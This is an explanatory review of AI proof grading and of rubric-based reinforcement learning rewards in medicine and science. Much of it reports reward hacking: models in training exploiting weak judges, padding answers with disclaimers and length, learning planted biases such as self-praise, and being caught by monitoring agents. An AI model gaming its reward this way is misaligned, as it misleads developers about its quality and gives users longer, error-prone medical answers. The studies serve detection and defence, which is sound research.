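At the 2025 IMO, the best AI systems, from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, scored 35 out of 42 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). At the 2026 contest in Shanghai, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), announced perfect scores. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got a perfect score (HotNews.ro, 2026, *Premieră*).

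Reports of further perfect scores need more caution. According to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), the IMO's organisers graded the Huawei and Xiaohongshu solutions, but four other systems got full marks in an investor's private test graded by AI agents. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a more careful unofficial test of five models, in which a different model audited each proof and three past medallists reviewed the audits. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems.

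School contests may soon be too easy to distinguish between the best systems. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. It scored lower on the university problems that Kong and colleagues collected, with 64.5% at undergraduate level and 48.9% at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. An automatic scorer graded its answers to the university problems.

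Models also still write "proofs" of false statements. MathArena takes statements from recent research papers, alters them to make them false, and asks models to prove them. GPT-5.5 avoided "proving" the false statement 72% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 16% of the time.

### One model in both roles

DeepSeekMath-V2 trains its scorer on experts' grades and its generator on the scorer's grades. The two models' weights stay close, though, because the generator starts each training iteration as a copy of the newly trained scorer. From the second iteration on, the scorer starts from a model that can both write and grade proofs. In the final competition runs, one model wrote and graded all the proofs.

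DeepSeek's model had practised on proofs with expert grades, whereas Pan and colleagues didn't train their judge, so this result need not contradict their essay experiment. The reward during the generator's training also came from a separate scorer, so the generator couldn't increase its reward by grading itself more leniently. After training, the model could combine the two roles.

Shao and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the combined model can judge its own proofs. On problems proposed for the 2024 IMO, the proofs it rated best scored well above its average proof, although these scores came from the team's own scorer. In the competitions, where mathematicians marked the proofs, the model's proofs of all the fully solved problems had passed all 64 gradings. On the other problems, the model usually identified the real faults in its proofs.

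Models that write proofs well don't necessarily grade them well. Kong and colleagues tested 11 models as both proof writers and graders on 31 difficult problems. Better writers were better at rejecting invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78), but they also tended to reject more valid ones, so the correlation between writing skill and overall grading skill was only 0.21.

Some evidence also supports using more than one scorer. Moshkov and colleagues graded 300 proofs from their search with three versions of the same Nemotron model, using a jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 as the reference. One version, fine-tuned on examples of proofs and gradings, wrongly accepted eight proofs even when acceptance required all eight of its gradings to agree. A version trained by reinforcement learning rejected six of those eight proofs, while the original model rejected only two. Scorers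 trained differently from the same model can evidently make different mistakes.

The panel accepted a proof only if all 16 gradings by the two specially trained versions were favourable. This strict rule let through 1.1% of incorrect proofs but rejected 81.3% of correct ones. Moshkov and colleagues preferred it because a wrong acceptance ends the search with a bad proof, whereas a wrongly rejected proof stays in the pool, where the generator can refine it or the system can still submit it. Requiring only 14 favourable gradings would have raised wrong acceptances to 17.0%, with 59.4% of correct proofs still rejected.

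### What the second scorer can't catch

The second scorer checks the first scorer's complaints and can remove invented faults, which makes the feedback more useful and stops false complaints from lowering a proof's label. It can't find a fault that the first scorer missed, because a clean report gives it nothing to check. The experts' grades compensated for this weakness during the first scorer's training, but there are no such grades in automatic labelling or the final search. The second scorer can also misjudge a complaint, and voting reduces only its random errors.

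Other models also often miss faults. In Kong and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to six olympiad problems and had two experts grade the resulting 48 proofs. The experts agreed with each other at 0.76, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts that well.

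Repeated grading doesn't remove every miss either. One proof in the Nemotron audit got full marks in all 24 gradings by the three versions, although a counterexample refutes its conclusion. At the 2026 IMO, the Nemotron system's own scorer and the outside jury of models from three other companies both put the system's total at about 32 points. The official graders gave it 30. The difference came from two problems on which both the scorer and the jury gave too much credit to proofs that officially earned one point out of seven.

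In a formal proof language such as Lean, a program checks every step, which guarantees that the proof is valid, but someone still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the problem. Writing such proofs is much harder for current models than writing informal ones. In MathArena's test of 41 statements from recent research, the best models proved only 17% in Lean.

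## Rubrics as training rewards in medicine and science

DeepSeek could grade every proof by the same rubric, but in medicine and science, what a good answer must contain depends on the question. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore gave each question its own rubric and used the resulting scores to train a language model.

The training data include about 20,000 questions in medicine and as many in science. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and its o3-mini wrote the scientific ones, both using reference answers. The average rubric has seven or eight criteria. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. Under its rubric, an answer earns 5 points for using the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents, and 4 for explaining why doctors correct the imbalance only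 partly at first.

### How a rubric score trains a model

The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged them. The training method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer only with the other answers to the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

R is an answer's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its group. Training makes answers with a positive A more probable and answers with a negative A less probable.

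Suppose four answers deserve scores of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. Their values of A are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so training favours the best one. A judge that adds 0.1 to every score leaves these values unchanged. But if the judge wrongly credits the worst answer with a criterion worth 0.3, that answer scores 0.7 and its A rises to 1.51, while the best answer's A falls to 0.30. A mistake that favours one kind of answer therefore teaches the model to write more answers of that kind.

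### Gains on medical and scientific tests

Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of scoring with a rubric. In one, the judge answered yes or no for each criterion, and the score was a weighted sum of the answers. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10. The second method worked better overall. The main baseline was a judge that gave a mark out of 10 without a rubric.

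Training on the rubric-guided mark raised scores over this baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. These gains are relative, so a 31% gain would turn a score of 20 into about 26. A generic rubric with the same four criteria for every question did worse than rubrics written for each question.

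In a further experiment, the researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| A mark out of 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| A mark out of 10, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric from a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric from a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
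| Rubric from people | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone accounts for much of the improvement, and a rubric based on that answer adds about 4 points. Without reference answers, it mattered surprisingly little which model wrote the rubrics. In a related test, training with rubrics from Qwen-7B-Instruct, a model no larger than the one being trained, gave a score of 31.9%, compared with 34.2% for rubrics from GPT-4o. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving the judge a checklist, rather than from expert knowledge in it. Rubrics also helped judges of every size, especially the smallest, to tell approved medical answers from deliberately worsened ones.

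One weakness of the main HealthBench result is that GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and test answers. The trained model could have gained points by learning which answers GPT-4o-mini tends to score highly. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so the smaller gain there is better evidence of real improvement.

Later work found gains in other settings. *Health-SCORE* (2026) selects the criteria relevant to each question from a shared set. Training on scores from these criteria beat training on generic or automatically generated rubrics, and the gains extended to medical tests from other sources. In *ClinAlign* (2026), training on draft rubrics produced strong gains, which were larger when physicians edited the rubrics. But scores on medical reasoning hardly changed, which suggests the training mostly made answers more helpful and safer. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*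 (2026), describes an experiment in which combining rubric rewards with ordinary answer-checking worked better than using either alone.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) trained models to write research plans. Human experts judged some of the results and preferred the trained models' plans overall, but the plans also became more complicated.

### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

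Mahmoud and colleagues, a team at the data company Scale AI that includes Gunjal, tested how much of a rising rubric score reflects better answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rewards from two judges of different quality, doing one run per judge in medicine and one per judge in science. The medical runs used about 12,500 training questions and the science runs about 19,800. All four runs had the same training settings.

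A panel of three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, provided the reference score. The panel used the same rubrics and formula as the training judges, but its verdicts never affected training. Before training, the researchers compared both judges with the panel's majority verdict.

| Training judge | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | Criteria wrongly credited, medicine | Criteria wrongly credited, science |
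|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |

Developers use weak judges to save money, because training needs a verdict on every answer at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Rubric Dropout* that their reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost 20 times as much per word as GPT-4o-mini. Cheaper judges have improved, though. GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller relative of the strong judge, agreed with the panel on 90.4% of criteria in medicine and 90.8% in science, although Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model with it.

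The panel is a stronger reference than the weak judge, but it can also be wrong. On separate sets of answers marked by medical and science experts, the panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on F1, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 100. Human graders agree with each other to a similar degree. The strong training judge scored about 80, so this test gives no reason to trust a single panel member over it. GPT-4o-mini scored only a few points lower, with 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. A judge can score almost as well as others on ordinary answers and still have faults that training will expose.

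### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often the model's latest gains came from such faults. They saved a copy of the model every 25 training steps and looked at the criteria that the training judge credited in the new copy's answers but had not credited in the previous copy's. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

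$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if the credit is new, and J is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Suppose that the training judge newly credits these four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Panel members who reject it | Weight counted as incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the right drug | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives the dose and how often to take it | 4 | 3 | 4 |
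| Explains why the drug suits this patient | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Advises a follow-up visit | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The rate is 4/14, or 29%, when the panel must be unanimous to reject a credit. It would be 7/14, or 50%, if a majority were enough. The unanimity rule favors the judge, so Mahmoud and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds.

| Run | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | Rose from 39% to 65% |
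| Science, weak judge | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise under the weak judge is more informative than the starting level. A borderline criterion can gain and lose credit from one saved copy of the model to the next, and it counts as new each time it regains credit. These credits are probably wrong more often than others, which could raise the rate even if the model exploited nothing. But this wouldn't obviously explain a steady increase or the difference between the judges.

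The model improved at first under the weak judge. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps, then levelled off and slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The weak judge's score peaked at or near the end of training, so a developer watching only that score would have seen no reason to stop training earlier.

HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, showed the same reversal. The score of the model trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The paper's text puts the loss at a quarter of the gain, but its scores give about a fifth. With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9% and stayed close to that. Even after the decline, the model trained with the weak judge scored higher on this test than it had before training.

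Each configuration ran only once, so random variation between training runs could affect the exact figures, but it is less likely to explain the overall pattern. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained in medicine under the weak judge, also started near 39%, and their rates rose by about 25 points. The panel gave larger models higher scores, but size did not protect against exploitation.

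Yang and colleagues, also at Scale AI, saw the same divergence in newer Qwen3 models. Their training judge was again GPT-4o-mini, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 provided the reference score. On difficult HealthBench questions, the reference score of an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the reference score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Late in training, answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

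Yang and colleagues point out that a reference judge that is simply too strict can't make one curve fall while the other rises, because a constant bias lowers every score by the same amount. A reference judge whose mistakes change as the answers change could produce this pattern, so it helps that the late answers were also visibly worse.

### Three recurring errors

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge gave credit that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation of each mistake, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three main groups. The examples here are hypothetical.

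| Error | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit for meeting part of a criterion | 36.0% | The criterion requires a drug's name and its main risk; the answer gives only the name |
| Treating something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | The criterion requires advice to stop a drug before surgery; the answer only mentions that the drug causes bleeding |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion requires the first-choice treatment for type 2 diabetes; the answer discusses diabetes drugs in general |

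Most errors in the first row occurred when a criterion joined two requirements and the judge checked only one. The judges made these errors even though they were instructed in the prompt to withhold credit in this situation.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect general difficulties in checking rubrics rather than the quirks of one model. However, the same two models, one of them GPT-5.4, explained and sorted both judges' errors, and their biases could make the proportions look more alike than they are. GPT-5.4 was also on the panel whose verdicts defined the errors.

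### Planting a known bias in the judge

In these experiments, nobody controlled which faults the judges had. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, took the opposite approach and added a known bias to the reward. One judge scored each answer against the rubric. A second judge looked for an irrelevant feature, and the reward was

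$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + 0.5\,b$$

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. Because the researchers recorded the two parts separately, they could see when the model began to pursue the bonus instead of better answers. They trained Qwen3-4B with four different features on two sets of tasks. The table shows the training step at which reward hacking began.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Following instructions | HealthBench |
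|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 116 | 91 |
| Blessings and similar closing phrases | No hacking | 68 |
| Praise for its own answer | 478 | 460 |
| A fixed three-part format | 301 | No hacking |

The model found a bias sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. Wang and colleagues measured this in the first 60 steps, before any hacking. On both sets of tasks, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in poor ones, so training for real quality discouraged it at first. Specific words and closing phrases were about equally common in good and poor answers, so training for quality did not discourage them. This explanation is based on six runs of one small model, but it held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

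By the same reasoning, a model should easily find GPT-4o-mini's natural errors. Ordinary training produces many answers that meet half of a criterion or cover roughly the right topic, because these are intermediate steps toward a good answer. This may be why the exploitation rate was already high at the first measurement.

How easily the model could produce a feature also affected how fast that feature spread. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it succeeded at least 95% of the time for three of them but only 66% of the time for the three-part format. After hacking began, the format spread much more slowly than the other features.

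The harm depended on the type of bias. Training without a bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with a bonus for certain words raised it only to 44.4, and training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. These runs are stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Scale AI studies because only the bonus changed. But a fixed bonus of half a point is cruder than the faults of a real judge, and the supposedly unbiased judge was also a language model with its own biases.

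Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training records for hacking. It has access to the questions, answers, rubrics and combined scores, but not the separate bonus, and it compares early answers with late ones. In the six runs where hacking occurred, its best version estimated the start of hacking to within 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that judged sampled steps one at a time missed three of the six. The comparison included no runs without hacking, so it doesn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

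### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

Replacing the weak judge with the strong one removed most of the wrongly credited criteria, but it couldn't fill gaps in the rubric. To see how much such gaps matter, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original medical model's answers to 500 questions with those of the model trained under the strong judge. The three panel models compared each pair of answers twice, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

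In the comparison without the rubric, the panel also rated five aspects of quality and gave an overall mark, each from 1 to 7.

| Aspect | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

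The trained model's answers were more complete but nearly three times as long, averaging about 5,800 characters against the original model's 2,100. Each panel member preferred the original model on at least 68% of the questions.

A stronger judge reduced the harm. In GPT-5.4's ratings without the rubric, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points. But even the best result, in science with the strong judge, had the trained model winning only 37.6% of the comparisons.

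These results are harder to interpret because the panel in the comparison without a rubric had instructions to count false claims and to score a short, accurate answer above a long one with several mistakes. That is a reasonable way to judge medical advice, but it amounts to a small rubric, and it penalises what the training had encouraged. Judges with neutral instructions might have preferred the original model less often. No people took part in this comparison, and readers of medical answers might value completeness more than the panel did.

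The effect was also milder on HealthBench questions, where the trained model's answers became only about two-thirds longer and its overall score when graded without a rubric fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02.

### Rewarding presence more than absence

Mahmoud and colleagues traced the problem to what the rubrics reward. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the 500 medical questions. Presence-based criteria reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain style. Absence-based criteria check that the answer avoids something, such as a false statement or an invented rule about who is eligible for a treatment. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%.

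| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Satisfied before training | Satisfied after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence-based | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Absence-based | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

Because of these weights, the decline in absence-based criteria lowered the total score by less than 0.2 points out of 100, while the rise in presence-based criteria added about 13.4. The largest single rise was for safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which a model can learn to add to every answer without learning any medicine. They appeared as required 60.4% of the time after training, up from 25.6% before.

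The imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should include but can't foresee every false statement it might contain. Gunjal and colleagues tried adding warnings about mistakes, which they call pitfall criteria. On 1,000 HealthBench questions, the trained model scored 37.2% whether or not the rubrics contained them. They suspect that a model has difficulty writing good pitfall criteria without knowing which mistakes are likely.

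The wording of the pitfalls may also have contributed. The instructions required each one to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". In the bicarbonate example, the pitfall deducts a point if the answer doesn't mention the risk of correcting the acidity too quickly. An answer can avoid the penalty only by including that fact, so the pitfall is in effect another presence-based criterion.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* uses the term "verbosity exploitation", meaning that longer answers pass more checks, for the behaviour that Mahmoud and colleagues found. Their statistics partly support this account. When they followed the same question through training, answers that satisfied more presence-based criteria also tended to be longer, with a correlation of 0.53, but there was no such relationship for absence-based criteria.

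Answers that satisfied more presence-based criteria also contained more false claims (correlation 0.20), but the share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to the number of criteria satisfied (−0.01). Longer answers therefore contained more errors mainly because they made more claims, not because each claim was less reliable. The panel's scale for factual correctness counted errors instead of dividing them by the number of claims, so the drop in that score may not mean that training made the model less knowledgeable. The added errors still matter, because a patient who acts on a false statement gains little from the true ones around it.

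All of this evidence is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a second model on rubrics with more weight on absence-based criteria, which would show whether the imbalance causes the padding.

The imbalance also affects the evidence for gains from rubric training. Presence-based criteria make up 76.1% of HealthBench's weight, so it also tends to reward answers that include more content. The medical model trained under the strong judge improved on HealthBench by about 10 points, even though the panel without a rubric mostly preferred the original. A higher HealthBench score shows that an answer contains more of what physicians asked for, but it is weaker evidence that they would prefer that answer.

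### A warning signal from the model's own probabilities

Running three leading models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs only the model in training and the rubric. It measures how close the model has come to answering as if it had seen the rubric:

1. Give the model a test question together with the rubric, and have it write ten answers.
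2. Calculate how probable the model finds each word of those answers when it can see the rubric.
3. Calculate the same probabilities when it sees only the question.
4. Subtract the first result from the second, using the average logarithm of the probabilities.

In symbols,

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big(\ell^{\text{question only}} - \ell^{\text{with rubric}}\big)$$

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token, a word or part of a word. The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the model learns. Suppose ℓ is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it. The gap is then −0.3, which means that taking the rubric away makes a typical token about 74% as probable as before. If training raises the second figure to −0.6, the gap shrinks to −0.1 and the ratio rises to about 90%.

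This works because the answers written with the rubric in view are a good target. In medicine, even the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the rubric. Without the rubric, it never scored above 0.38 under the weak judge at any stage of training. The researchers also checked that the answers written with the rubric stayed good throughout both runs with the weak judge. If those answers had deteriorated, the gap could have closed without any improvement in the answers written without the rubric.

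In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap and the panel's score both stopped improving midway through training, while the training judge's score kept rising. In every run, the gap reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. Longer answers don't explain this, because answers grew most under the weak judge, where the gap stopped closing.

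The practical benefit for a developer was modest. In medicine with the weak judge, across three model sizes, stopping training at the gap's best value reduced the panel's score by at most 0.13%, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training judge's highest score.

The gap also can't reveal requirements the rubric omits, because it compares the model's answers with answers written to satisfy that rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training, but the panel preferred the original model's answers to the finished model's when it judged them without the rubric.

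## Finding and repairing gaps in a rubric

A stronger judge can't make up for a requirement that the rubric leaves out. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), compared an AI system's reward to what economists call an incomplete contract, one that doesn't cover every situation that might arise. Practically all contracts are incomplete, since nobody can foresee everything. Law and custom fill many of the gaps in contracts between people. For example, a builder knows not to knock down the neighbour's fence even if the contract doesn't mention it.

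When a rubric omits a requirement, a model in training earns the same score whether or not it meets that requirement. If ignoring the requirement makes other points easier to earn, training favours answers that ignore it. The long, error-prone medical answers that Mahmoud and colleagues observed are an example.

### Omitted and vague criteria

A rubric can omit a criterion or word it too vaguely. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives an example of each, both with rubrics that a language model wrote from the question alone. In the first, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia. It gets full marks because the rubric checks only the name of the capital. In the second, an answer describes convergence wrongly but gets full marks because the rubric requires a definition without specifying what a correct one contains.

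Vague criteria and missing criteria need different remedies. A knowledgeable judge might reject the false definition by reading the vague criterion sensibly, but a judge that follows the rubric can't deduct a point for putting Paris in Asia, because no criterion covers that error. Vagueness is also easier to detect, since two judges will sometimes grade the same answer differently, whereas they can agree perfectly on a wrong grade when a criterion is missing.

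Yang, Zhang and colleagues repair the first rubric by adding a check on the false fact and the second by spelling out the definition. The added check covers only one false claim an answer could make about Paris. A broader criterion, such as "makes no false claims", would cover the others but be much harder to grade.

### Human and model-written rubrics

Rubrics written by models are much worse than human ones on difficult cases. RubricBench contains 1,147 pairs of answers, selected because their surface features often mislead judges, with a human verdict on which answer in each pair is better. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B choose the better answer in each pair using different rubrics or none, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

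| What the judge used | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.2% |
| A rubric it wrote itself | 59.0% |
| Criteria learned from other pairs of answers | 82.8% |
| A rubric written by people | 83.1% |

The judge was the same throughout, so the 24-point difference between using its own rubrics and using human ones comes from the rubrics. Using a stronger model, GPT-5.4, barely helped. It scored 60.3% when it wrote and applied its own rubrics. Sun, Li and colleagues argue that models list general virtues such as clarity and completeness, which both answers usually have, while people name the point on which the two answers differ, such as a missing safety warning.

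RubricBench probably exaggerates the problem, because its pairs are unusually hard. But a poor rubric can still be worse than none. On three broader benchmarks, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% without a rubric and only 78.5% with one it wrote itself.

To produce the learned criteria in the table, a model compares pairs of answers from a large collection of preferences and proposes criteria that separate the better answer from the worse, rather than describing a good answer. The method keeps about 1,000 criteria, learns a weight for each, and selects six for each new prompt. Weighting the criteria was apparently as important as finding them, since giving the selected criteria equal weights cut accuracy from 82.8% to 64.3% and removed more than three-quarters of the gain over self-written rubrics.

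The learned and human rubrics were almost equally accurate but made different mistakes, disagreeing on 26.8% of the pairs. One user wanted a self-introduction for graduate school polished. The learned criteria favoured a tidy list of suggestions, while the human rubric favoured the answer that contained the revised text. Human rubrics have gaps too. When another user wanted a short, polite email, the human rubric rewarded completeness and so favoured a longer reply with unrequested material.

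Generated rubrics show a similar shortfall on professional questions. *GenRubric* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) ranked eight models by their answers to 700 questions in medicine, finance, law and research, once with expert rubrics and once with generated ones. The two rankings correlated at 0.43 when GPT-5.2 wrote the generated rubrics, 0.41 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, and 0.46 with the best of the paper's own specially trained models. Two experts' rubrics would presumably differ too, so a correlation of 1 isn't a realistic target.

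### Attacking the rubric before training

A model in training finds gaps by producing answers that exploit them. RubricArmor, the system that Yang, Zhang and colleagues built, runs this search in advance. Each round has four steps:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion but has a serious defect, and names the defect.
2. A verifier grades the answer. If it gets full marks, a quality judge checks that the defect is real and makes the answer substantially worse.
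3. A repair agent revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The verifier grades the same answer again. The system keeps the revision only if the answer now loses points and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria remain intact.

The process ends after seven rounds, or after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision. A memory of earlier attacks and repairs helps later revisions avoid reopening old gaps.

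In tests on nine sets of paired answers, with labels showing which answer is better, RubricArmor's rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time. The figure was 70.1% for rubrics that the same model wrote in a single attempt and 74.0% for those from the best competing method.

Writing an actual bad answer was essential. When the attacker only described possible defects, accuracy was 71.7%. When it wrote answers that satisfied the rubric but had no deliberate defects, and the quality judge didn't check them, accuracy was 72.8%. On one group of tests, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7, so the system mostly improved existing criteria instead of adding new ones.

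The main weakness is that one model, Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, filled every role except the verifier's. If it doesn't recognise a type of error, it is unlikely to plant that error as an attacker or confirm it as the quality judge. Rubrics from stronger models may also need less repair. GLM-5.1's first drafts already scored 85.4%, and RubricArmor raised their accuracy by only 0.9 points, compared with 11.5 points for Gemini's rubrics on the same tests.

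### Testing criteria on strong and weak answers

RubricArmor judges a rubric by the bad answers it passes. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) also check whether each criterion favours the right answers. They collect five answers from a strong model, GPT-5.1, and three from a weak one, Llama-3.1-8B, and grade every answer three times on every criterion. A criterion's edge is its pass rate on the strong model's answers minus its pass rate on the weak model's.

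Suppose strong answers pass a criterion in 12 of 15 gradings and weak answers pass it in 3 of 9. The criterion's edge, the difference between these pass rates, is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47, so the criterion is useful. If strong answers pass another criterion, perhaps one that requires a closing summary, in 6 of 15 gradings and weak answers pass it in 6 of 9, its edge is −0.27, and it probably rewards the wrong thing.

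Rubricon starts with five draft rubrics and selects the one whose criteria have the highest average edge. It then adds criteria from four sources: the rejected drafts, the task's explicit requirements, deliberately bad answers whose flaws the rubric may miss, and answers written to satisfy the whole rubric that still lack something. It then removes any criterion that has an edge below −0.10 or that an evasive or weak answer could satisfy. The researchers ran the adding and removing steps twice.

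The generated rubrics were judged by how closely their rankings of eight models' answers matched those from expert rubrics. Across four benchmarks, the correlation averaged 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best competing method. The table covers the first round.

| After this step | Correlation with expert rankings | Criteria per rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Average draft | 0.359 | 20.6 |
| Selecting one draft | 0.364 | 20.6 |
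| Adding from rejected drafts | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| Adding missing task requirements | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| Adding from deliberately bad answers | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| Adding from incomplete answers | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| Removing bad criteria | 0.408 | 26.7 |

The step most similar to RubricArmor's attack produced the largest gain. Selecting the best draft added almost nothing, although it requires many gradings. Removing criteria helped more than selection, but it relies on the edge, which counts whatever strong models do more often as good. If strong models write longer answers that therefore contain more false claims, a criterion against false claims could have a negative edge. Rubricon would then delete it, even though medical rubrics already lack criteria of this kind.

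### Hiding criteria at random

Rubric Dropout, which Yang, Guo and colleagues developed in their study of reward hacking in medicine and science, leaves the wording alone. At each training step, it ignores a random share of the criteria but always keeps at least three. The reward becomes

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

where w is a criterion's weight, s is 1 if the answer satisfies it, and m is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if not. All 16 answers to a question share the same selection. Otherwise, one answer might outscore another only because it faced easier criteria.

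Suppose two answers are each 4 points better than average, one because of a single 4-point criterion and the other because of four 1-point criteria. If each criterion has an even chance of being hidden, both answers lead by 2 points on average. But the first answer's lead is always 0 or 4 points, while the second's is between 1 and 3 points seven times in eight. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a less reliable reward than an answer that is better in many ways. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as intuition and don't claim to have proved it explains their results.

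The table gives Qwen3-8B's average reference score between steps 400 and 600, again from Claude Sonnet 4.6. During these steps, the model trained on the full rubric was already getting worse.

| Share of criteria hidden | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| 20% | 28.7 | Not tested |
| 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| 40% | 28.5 | Not tested |
| 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |
| 60% | 27.7 | Not tested |

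Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the reference score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half of the criteria hidden, compared with 21.5 points with none hidden. The peaks were similar, so a developer who had a reliable reference score and stopped training at the peak would gain little from dropout.

The medical differences may also be due to chance, because nearly every setting had only one run. The exception was a 4-billion-parameter model trained twice on medicine with half of the criteria hidden. Its two runs scored 23.1 and 26.2, a larger difference than any effect in the medical column. The science results are more convincing. Across three model sizes and both subjects, only one run with 30% or 50% of the criteria hidden averaged less than the matching run on the full rubric. That run was the weaker of the two repeated medical runs, and it averaged 0.1 points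 less.

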